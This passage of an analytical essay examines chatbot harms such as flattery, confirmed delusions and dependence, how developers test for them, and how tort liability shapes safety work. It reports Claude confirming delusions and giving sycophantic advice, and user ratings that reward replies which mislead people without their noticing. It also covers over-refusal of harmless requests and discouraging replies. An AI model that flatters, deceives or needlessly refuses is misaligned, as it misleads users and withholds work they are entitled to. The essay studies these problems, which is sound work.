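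Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A conversation could get this rating if Claude confirmed a delusion, such as a belief in a government plot against the user. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but still appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

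The researchers separately counted signs that harm had already happened. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. Some had ended relationships or confronted imagined conspirators. Others had sent a message that Claude wrote and then told it things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found no cases where they could tell that Claude had distorted someone's moral judgment. At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with distorted beliefs and 18,000 with regretted actions.

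Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a decision never tell the chatbot. But the classifier could also overcount. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even if nobody was harmed. The researchers used several stages of screening, which should reduce false alarms, and they warn against treating the rates as precise.

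Their results on user ratings help explain what went wrong with GPT-4o. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those where users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A developer that trains on ratings will therefore learn about the mistakes users notice, but it may also reward the model for misleading users who never find out.

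In the same sample, signs of disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### How Anthropic tests for flattery and delusion

Anthropic began testing for sycophancy in 2022, before it released Claude to the public and at least a year and a half before Garcia sued Character Technologies. An undated Anthropic post on users' wellbeing describes the methods the company was using by late 2025.

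In Anthropic's main test, one Claude model plays a user and talks to the model under test for dozens of exchanges. A third model grades the conversation for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions, and people check some of the grades. Because the conversations are long, the test could catch a problem that develops gradually, as Brooks's did. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on both measures. These are relative scores, so they don't show how often any of the models would flatter a real user. Anthropic also released a version of the test called Petri, which lets outsiders compare models from different developers.

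A harder test gives the new model part of a real conversation that a user shared with the company. The model has to continue as if it had written the earlier replies, which makes it more difficult to change direction. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. On the equivalent test for sycophancy, it corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

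The two tests aren't directly comparable. Anthropic didn't select the sycophancy conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. But its explanation for the low score shows that it was willing to accept some sycophancy in exchange for a friendlier model. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. A developer probably wouldn't make the same trade in its replies to suicidal users. Claude's website also shows a banner with crisis resources when a separate model detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, but the post describes no similar warning for flattery.

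Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) studied ordinary use. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic kept one per user and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Claude might, for example, agree that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It was also sycophantic more often when the user pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%.

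Anthropic concentrated on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations, even though the rate was higher for spirituality. Going by number makes sense when a harm is small in each case but very common. A developer trying to avoid lawsuits would instead focus on the few conversations most likely to end in a serious injury.

Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios that imitated how users push back. The model in training produced two replies to each, and another Claude model graded them against the company's written principles. In tests again starting from conversations where an older model had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic notes that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of this came from the new training.

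Results for later models have been mixed. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls sycophancy "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but reports slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Counting these is sensible, because a model could get a perfect score for avoiding flattery by criticizing everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed about as well as earlier models on user wellbeing, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with these mostly by changing the standing instructions on its website. The following month, it described Opus 5's wellbeing results as comparable to Opus 4.8's.

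### Why these harms rarely lead to lawsuits

Suppose a man argues with his sister about who should look after their mother. He describes the argument to a chatbot, which tells him that he has been generous and his sister is manipulative. He never apologizes, and they don't speak for two years. He may well consider the estrangement one of the worst things that ever happened to him, but he would have almost no chance of winning a lawsuit against the developer.

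He has no physical injury, so he would need one of the exceptions for emotional distress. Courts usually want the distress to be serious, and he has no diagnosis, which the new European directive would also require.

He would also have to prove that he would probably have made up with his sister if the chatbot had been more honest. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that flattery makes people less willing to apologize, by an average of half a point on a seven-point scale. A court can't infer from that average what this man would have done, because he might have been just as stubborn after talking to a friend instead.

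The developer could then argue that he accepted the risk, since he chose to ask a chatbot, agreed to terms that warned him about mistakes, and perhaps gave the reply a thumbs-up. But people generally have to understand a risk before the law treats them as having accepted it, and users may not recognize flattery. Participants in the experiments called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had talked to the critical one. Still, a jury might have little sympathy for him because he got the answer he was hoping for.

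Even if he could overcome all this, such a lawsuit would seldom be worth the money, because most people lose much less than he did. If flattery costs each of 50 million users the equivalent of $20 a year, the total is $1 billion, as much as a hundred wrongful death verdicts of $10 million each. But no lawyer will take a $20 case, and filing a small claim in California costs $30.

Class actions let people combine small claims, but they work best when everyone suffered the same loss in the same way, such as an identical overcharge. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures and injuries differed so much. Users' conversations with a chatbot differ even more. OpenAI's terms for American users also include an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver, and federal law generally lets companies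 enforce such terms.

The sister may have lost as much as her brother, and she never used the chatbot or agreed to its terms. She has little legal recourse. Some states still let people sue an outsider who destroyed their marriage, but most have abolished that claim, and it never covered siblings.

A state attorney general doesn't have to prove any of this about a particular user, and several of the states suing OpenAI complain about flattery and dependence. But the states filed those suits in 2026, so the suits can't be why Anthropic began a test in 2022 or why OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025.

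### What developers measure, and what they could measure

Developers do some work on harms that people can't sue over. One reason is that sycophancy also makes a model less useful for work. A programmer who wrongly blames a bug on the database needs a model that will disagree, and a company that asks for a review of its sales forecast needs one that will point out problems. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to test for sycophancy even if nobody used chatbots for personal advice.

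That reason doesn't apply to dependence, since a user who depends on a chatbot is likely to keep paying for it. Work on dependence is therefore better evidence that a developer cares about its users, or at least about its reputation with them. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and its part in the MIT trial count in its favor. Anthropic's post on wellbeing gives scores for suicide, sycophancy and delusion but not for dependence, although Sharma and colleagues looked for attachment and reliance in real conversations.

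Most of this work measures what the model writes. A lower sycophancy score means Claude disagrees with people more often when it should, but it doesn't show whether they make better decisions. A model could also stop flattering users while they still depend on it to write every message to their partners. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked if they hadn't asked Claude.

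Developers have good reasons to measure replies. A grader can score thousands of them overnight, before anyone uses the model, and engineers can train the model on the results. A four-week trial is slow for a company that releases a new model every month or two, and asking users about their loneliness or marriages raises privacy problems.

But developers could measure outcomes far more often than they do. They already give some users a new model and others the old one, then compare the two groups' ratings and usage. OpenAI did this with the GPT-4o update and learned that users liked it. The company could also have asked volunteers in both groups a few questions about loneliness a month later.

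Detecting small effects requires large samples, which these companies can get more easily than a university can. Loneliness scores in the MIT trial had a standard deviation of 0.77. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two models, a developer would need about 23,000 people in each group. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is a small fraction of 1%.

Legal risk could be one reason not to try. An internal study showing that a product makes its users lonelier would be much more useful to a plaintiff than a middling score on a sycophancy test. OpenAI published the MIT trial, which suggests that this risk doesn't always stop a developer, although the trial's results were mild.

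Anthropic says it wants to use an AI interviewer to follow up with people after they get guidance from Claude. This would be an improvement if the interviewer asked what people did as well as whether the advice helped, because the man who stopped speaking to his sister might sincerely say it helped.

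## Does liability steer safety effort, and towards what?

A company that pays for only part of the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent the rest. Simple algebra shows how much this could matter for chatbots. Evidence from medicine, a shared safety benchmark and developers' own test results gives some idea of whether companies behave this way.

### How much a developer would spend

Let H be the expected cost of a harm, in dollars, if a developer does nothing to prevent it. Spending x dollars on prevention reduces that cost to H·exp(−x/c), where c is larger for harms that are more expensive to prevent. Each additional c dollars removes about 63% of the remaining cost, so each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before.

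The total cost to society is the cost of prevention plus the remaining harm, x + H·exp(−x/c). It is lowest at x = c·ln(H/c), where the last dollar of prevention removes one dollar of harm. A developer that cares only about its own costs, and expects to pay a share q of the harm through lawsuits (the recoverable share), would spend c·ln(qH/c) instead. If qH is below c, it spends nothing, because even the first dollar of prevention would save it less than a dollar.

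Suppose H is $2 billion and c is $10 million. These numbers are invented, and so are the results in the table.

| Recoverable share | Spending on prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the social best) | $53 million | $10 million | $63 million |
| 50% | $46 million | $20 million | $66 million |
| 5% | $23 million | $200 million | $223 million |
| 1% | $7 million | $1 billion | $1.007 billion |
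| 0.5% or less | nothing | $2 billion | $2 billion |

As long as the developer spends anything on safety, the remaining harm is c/q, where q is the share of the harm it pays for. Courts could therefore undercompensate bereaved families by half and lose very little prevention. But when almost nobody recovers anything, a small increase in q prevents much more harm. Raising q from 1% to 5% makes the developer spend another $16 million, which prevents another $800 million of harm.

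The recoverable share depends on how many victims sue, how many of those get paid, and how much of their loss the payment covers. If one victim in ten sues, half of those who sue win or settle, and the payments cover 80% of their losses, the share is 4%. It could well be that low even for physical injuries. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* reports that injuries from medical care are common, but patients seldom pursue claims and only a small fraction of injuries lead to payment. A death linked to a chatbot is easier to notice than most medical errors, so the recoverable share for such deaths is probably higher.

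Punitive damages directly push the effective share above 100%, and lost reputation can too. If a death causes $10 million of harm, and the developer pays $6 million in damages and loses $9 million in profit from customers who leave, it bears 150% of the harm. In the example, it would then spend $57 million, about $4 million too much. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of research which found that reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose in court. The studies date from 1983 and 1993, and one is about corporate fraud, so they are only a rough guide to AI companies.

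The formula also assumes that the developer pays its share however careful it was. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing. Suppose a court treats $53 million as reasonable care and can check what the developer spent. At a 50% share, a developer that spends $46 million can expect to pay another $10 million in damages, so it would rather spend the $53 million. At a 1% share, its spending and expected damages total only $17 million, so it accepts the liability. The developer switches to spending $53 million when its share rises above 1/e, or about 37%. A clear negligence standard would therefore widen the gap in safety spending between well-compensated harms and the rest. In practice, courts have no clear standard for how much a developer should do about suicide, let alone dependence, so the switch would be much less sharp.

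### When one harm takes effort from another

So far, weak liability for depression leaves depression neglected, but work on depression and work on suicide do not take effort from each other. Liability can shift effort from one harm to another only if the two kinds of work compete.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for employees. In one example, a teacher covers basic skills and higher-order thinking, but a test can measure only the basic skills. A bonus for test scores makes the teacher put more effort into basic skills, partly by putting less into teaching higher-order thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students answers to the state test.

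If the test measures basic skills perfectly, the best bonus for an extra hour on them is B₁ − B₂k, where B₁ is the value of another hour on basic skills, B₂ is the value of another hour on thinking, and k is the hours the teacher takes from thinking for each extra hour on basic skills. If those hours are worth $30 and $40, and k is one half, the best bonus is $10, instead of the $30 it would be if k were 0. If k is 1, the best bonus is −$10, so any bonus does harm.

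Their result for a building contractor is stronger. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but not whether the contractor was attentive and gave good advice. If the job is worthless without that attention, and the contractor would do some work for a fixed fee, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality.

Damages give developers a financial reason to prevent the harms that courts compensate. Suppose suicide and depression each fit the example above, except that 50% of the harm from suicide is recoverable and only 1% of the harm from depression is. The developer spends $46 million on preventing suicide and $7 million on preventing depression, and about $1.02 billion of harm remains. If it had split the same $53 million evenly, only $283 million of harm would remain.

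Suppose the share for suicide rises to 100%. If the safety budget can grow, spending on suicide rises to $53 million and spending on depression doesn't change. If the budget is fixed, the developer moves about $3.5 million from depression to suicide. That prevents $6 million of harm from suicide and adds $414 million of harm from depression.

Whether this applies to a real safety team depends on which resources are scarce. Experienced researchers and testing time before a release are hard to expand quickly, so a new legal deadline on suicide probably delays other work, but a rich developer can hire more people over a year or two. Work on one harm can also help prevent another. For example, training a model to stay reliable over hundreds of messages protects both suicidal users and users with delusions. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when tasks complement each other like this, a stronger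 reward for one increases effort on the other. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. A developer could do this by giving dependence its own team, with a budget that can't be redirected in response to a lawsuit over a death.

### Three explanations for what developers do

The best argument that legal categories misdirect effort is how much harm falls outside them. Eight months of severe depression is worse than many broken bones, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could cause thousands of such episodes for every death. Lawyers bring deaths to a developer's attention, engineers build tests for them, and people then work to improve the scores. Depression can end up a low priority without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

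A defender of the current priorities could reply that severe and provable harms should come first. Death is irreversible, and no payment makes up for it. Developers also have a fairly clear idea of what a chatbot should avoid telling someone who is planning suicide, so spending money on better replies probably helps. Nobody knows how to make a chatbot that reliably reduces loneliness. If a harm is so hard to prevent that c exceeds H, the best amount for society to spend on preventing it is zero. Requiring proof of injury also keeps companies from spending heavily on harms that may not exist.

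Legal categories may also matter less than publicity, customers, regulation and the values of a developer's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic were working on self-harm and flattery before anyone sued over a chatbot death, and OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because of a problem that hardly anyone could sue over. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026, but a company that loses customers because its chatbot is creepy or useless feels the effect within weeks.

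These explanations lead to different predictions. If liability has a strong effect, professionals in other fields should behave differently when people can sue them. If legal categories of injury shape safety work, a benchmark that many developers share should cover physical injury well but distress and financial loss poorly. If developers mainly fear lawsuits, they should accept many needless refusals from their chatbots.

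### Doctors whom some patients can't sue

Researchers have studied the effect of lawsuits most closely in medicine, where "defensive medicine" means care that doctors provide to protect themselves from lawsuits. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* explains that defensive medicine is hard to measure because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients can't. The US military's health system is one such place. Active-duty service members can't sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their family members can, and anyone can sue over negligent care at a civilian hospital.

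Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied hospital closures on military bases, which changed where people got care for reasons unrelated to their health. Service members who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, while family members who moved already had it. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of lawsuits from that of changing hospitals. Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive.

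In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the two said that much of the difference seemed to come from diagnostic tests. An unnecessary scan leaves a record that helps the doctor in court even if it doesn't help the patient. Similarly, a disclaimer or a hotline number could help a chatbot developer in court even if it doesn't help the user.

The results suggest that liability modestly increases effort, and that the extra effort can be wasted. This may not carry over to chatbot developers, who pay for their own tests, whereas hospitals can often charge someone else for another scan. The study also compares doctors who face lawsuits with doctors who don't, so it can't show whether doctors neglect the kinds of harm that courts rarely compensate, which would be closer to the question about chatbots.

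Doctors' fears are also only loosely related to the law. According to *Defensive Medicine*, a review article, 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practiced defensively, but so did 64% in the five states with the lowest. If engineers are similar, headlines about lawsuits will influence them more than the rules on when people can recover damages for distress. A large developer has lawyers who know those rules, so the company's decisions may reflect the law more closely than an individual doctor's do.

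Another review, *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine*, notes that many studies found no significant link between higher malpractice risk and better care. Part of the reason may be that payments are poorly matched to negligence. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* says that many invalid claims succeed, and that payments may depend more on how badly the patient was hurt than on how good the care was. This gives doctors some reason to avoid patients who are likely to do badly. The equivalent for a chatbot developer would be to make the chatbot refuse to talk to distressed people instead of improving how it talks to them.

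Product liability suits can also improve safety by uncovering information. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study in which Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that private lawyers' investigations directly helped to start car recalls. The suits against OpenAI might work similarly. The Raine family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch the model a day before a Google product. If that is true, customers and regulators would want to know it regardless of what a jury awards.

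Lawsuits and publicity are hard to treat as competing explanations, because much of the publicity comes from lawsuits. Public pressure could therefore reflect the law's bias. A lawyer who can choose between clients will usually represent the family of a teenager who died rather than a lonely adult, and reporters then write about the teenager.

### Twelve hazards in a shared benchmark

AILuminate is a standard safety test from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks for AI. Researchers from Google, Meta, Nvidia and many universities helped write it, so it is a reasonable guide to which harms the industry agrees on. Version 1.0 grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on 12 hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

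| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Specialized advice; sexual content |

The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, so the five physical hazards account for 5,000 of the 12,000 prompts, and copyright has as many as suicide. Equal numbers mostly make the scores equally precise and shouldn't be taken as a judgment of importance. Still, if the industry tested mainly for physical injury, one would expect more than 5,000 of the prompts to cover it.

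The paper says that nonphysical hazards may cause psychological, social or economic damage, but it has no category for flattery, emotional dependence or encouragement of delusions. The five nonphysical hazards it lists are mostly things that the law already treats as crimes or civil wrongs. In an earlier paper, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a hazard had to meet at least one of several criteria to be chosen. One was that people around the world widely recognize the harm as illegal.

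Law therefore seems to have shaped this benchmark, though mostly through ideas about what is illegal. American limits on recovering damages for distress probably had little direct influence. A group drawn from many countries would find it much easier to agree that fraud and child abuse belong on the list than to agree on how much a chatbot should praise its users.

The rules for specialized advice (health, finance, law and elections) look more like legal self-protection. A reply passes if it contains a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and graders are told to ignore whether the advice is true. If the woman who asked how long she had to move her retirement savings were told "You have 90 days, but check with an accountant", the reply would pass, although relying on it would cost her $32,000. The correct reply, "You have 60 days", would fail because it has no disclaimer.

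The rule may exist because a disclaimer is much easier to grade than an answer about tax. But a developer that trained its model to do well on this category would get better legal protection without giving better advice.

AILuminate also uses single prompts and single replies. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hazards that emerge over a long conversation and the cumulative effects of repeated use. No test in this format could detect dependence, even if its developers wanted to measure it. Their list sorts dangerous content and was not meant to measure the risk of actual harm.

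The gaps can spread when others reuse the list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small safety filter with seven categories based on AILuminate's twelve. Its designers merged some hazards because they had too little public training data to treat them separately. They also extended the advice category to cover harms the original left out, so developers can reuse the list without keeping all its gaps. But such filters are likely to leave out harms that nobody has collected examples of.

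### Refusals and discouraging replies

If developers behaved like defensive doctors, their chatbots would often refuse reasonable requests about sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports how often the model refused such requests in two settings: through the API, the interface that businesses build on, and with the extra safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website.

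| Test with single requests | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The extra instructions prevented some unsafe replies but also caused more needless refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many requests are harmful and how serious the harm would be. Suppose one in every 100 sensitive requests is harmful. Among 100,000 requests, the instructions would prevent about 25 unsafe replies and cause about 940 needless refusals. That would be worthwhile if the 25 replies were about killing someone, but probably not if they were about minor drug offenses. The needless refusals also matter because their increase since the previous Sonnet model was mostly in questions about explosives, including questions about safety procedures.

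Even so, a refusal rate of 1.5% is low. Anthropic reported very low refusal rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but also some worse results on suicide and self-harm. It later found that Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but gave undesirable replies to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A company that put avoiding liability first would be unlikely to release models with that pattern. However, this evidence comes from one developer, and the weaker safety results may have been accidents of training.

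Caution can also take less visible forms than refusal. In conversations about self-harm, Sonnet 5 became more likely to suggest a diagnosis, usually depression, that the user had not mentioned. This looks a little like a doctor ordering an extra scan to guard against a lawsuit, though concern for users could explain it just as easily.

The model's slightly more discouraging tone probably has a different cause. Anthropic thinks it may be connected to the reduction in flattery. Few users can sue over the harm flattery does, so if Anthropic is right, fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for this form of overcaution.

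The same tests show how much single-prompt testing can miss. Through the API, Sonnet 5 replied safely to 98.8% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 63% of longer conversations. With the website's instructions, that figure rose to 90%. The longer tests are harder, and the 63% has a margin of error of 10 points either way. But a developer that tested only single prompts, as AILuminate does, would think it had almost solved the problem of suicide, the harm most likely to lead to a large judgment.

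### Does liability discourage investigation?

A developer can also respond to the threat of lawsuits by learning less about its product. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of tort law. A study that finds a risk helps plaintiffs prove that the product causes harm. It also shows that the company knew about the risk, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and liability gives them another.

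He thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals. Regulators can require carmakers and chemical companies to test their products, and outside scientists can often run their own studies. But the companies that build advanced AI have most of the expertise on it and nearly all the data about how people use it.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on a study that has a 20% chance of finding that its chatbot causes depression, with harm worth $50 million, and that a $5 million change would then prevent all of it. The study's expected net benefit to society is $8 million, which is 20% of the $45 million the change would save, minus the cost of the study. Without the study, victims can prove so little that the developer expects to pay only 1% of any harm, or $100,000 on average. With the study, it would spend $1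 million and have a 20% chance of needing to spend another $5 million, for an expected total of $2 million, which is $1.9 million more than it expects to pay without the study.

The best reply is that testing is also evidence of care. When OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint, it argued that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and pointed to its published scores. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, which is hard to argue without having tested anything.

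Liability discourages research most where victims have the least evidence of their own. A family that loses a child to suicide will sue whether or not the developer has studied suicide, and the chat logs exist anyway, so the developer gains by having tested. Users who became slightly more depressed may never suspect the chatbot unless the developer's research links it to their depression, so doing that research could expose the developer to claims it would not otherwise face.

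Some scholars would replace negligence with strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Plaintiffs would no longer need to prove carelessness, which would remove one reason for developers to avoid keeping internal records. But plaintiffs would still need to prove causation, and evidence of it would become more valuable to them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was used, whereas if the model had run on the developer's own servers, there would be a log. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the untraceable release, while under negligence a jury might find that choice careless.

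In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) is more confident in existing law. She argues that courts should ask only whether a general type of harm was foreseeable, since developers could otherwise escape liability because nobody predicted the exact failure. When a harm can't be traced to one developer, she suggests dividing the damages among developers by market share, as California's courts did when women couldn't tell which company had made the drug that injured them. This could encourage developers to keep better records of where their products go. But courts have been reluctant to extend the rule beyond that drug, which was the same whichever company made it, and chatbots differ a lot.

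Lior also expects liability insurers to encourage care, which looks less likely now that many can exclude generative AI from their policies.

Developers publish some unflattering results, including Sonnet 5's 63%. That counts against the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's argument. But nobody outside a company can count the studies it decided not to run, so the published record will always understate this problem.

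### Comparing the remedies

Wider duties of care would increase the share of distress and lost money for which people can recover damages. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty, which judges a model's behavior by human standards, is a moderate version. He also considers borrowing from contract law. Suppose a small shop's chatbot makes an offer that the shop never authorized, and a customer loses money by relying on it. If neither contract law nor the law on agents makes the shop pay, the developer might owe the customer damages for carelessly releasing a model that makes such offers.

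In the example at the start, a small increase in a very low share prevents a lot of harm, so a new duty could be useful without compensating everyone. But it would help only people who know that the chatbot harmed them and can prove it. Someone with a psychotic illness and detailed chat logs would benefit greatly, while someone who has slowly lost touch with friends would get almost no help. The duty could also make developers more reluctant to study distress.

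Fixed damages work better for small losses because victims don't have to prove how much they lost, but they are hard to set at the right level. Suppose a chatbot's flattery costs the average user $20 and a statute awards $1,000 to anyone who sues and wins. The developer pays the full cost of the harm if one user in 50 wins such a suit, but ten times that if one in five does. In the second case, the developer might make the chatbot cold and evasive with everyone.

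A statute also has to define the violation, and developers will concentrate on whatever the definition covers. If a law awards $1,000 for each missing break reminder, developers will make sure the reminders appear reliably. This is the same problem as teaching to the test, except that the statutory violation is a worse measure of the intended goal.

Required testing doesn't depend on anyone suing. Ramakrishnan concludes that developers should be legally required to investigate and reduce risks, with government officials or private experts checking their work. He also suggests that legislatures could increase the damages when a developer failed to look for the harm or to hire independent evaluators to look for it. Developers would then pay more for not looking, but only when the harm led to a successful lawsuit. A direct requirement to test is therefore more promising for dependence and mild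 depression.

The requirement would have to cover the right harms. If regulators adopted AILuminate's current list, developers would have to test for copyright violations but not for dependence. Regulators could instead ask for results from long conversations, and for occasional surveys that compare users of a new model with users of the old one. They should also keep some of the test secret, as MLCommons does with its official prompts and the models that grade the replies, because a developer that knew them could train its chatbot to pass without making it much safer.

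A legislature could address companies' reluctance to investigate most directly by stopping plaintiffs from using a company's internal safety studies to prove that it was negligent. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove the shop was negligent, because otherwise shops might leave steps broken.

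Fully protecting developers' internal studies from use in court would go too far, because a developer could learn that its chatbot makes people ill, do nothing, and keep the best evidence out of court. A narrower rule could protect a developer from punitive damages based on a study if the developer promptly published the results and acted on them. Victims could still use the study to prove that the chatbot caused their illness. Because such proof is so useful to plaintiffs, developers would still have some reason to avoid research, so the rule would work best alongside a requirement to do it.

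For severe mental illness, a wider duty seems worth its costs, because victims have large losses and often good records. For small harms spread across millions of users, required testing with limited protection for the results seems better than more lawsuits. Testing would probably also be cheap. If each study cost $1 million (an invented figure), a developer could run seven for what it spends on prevention in the example when the recoverable share is 1%.
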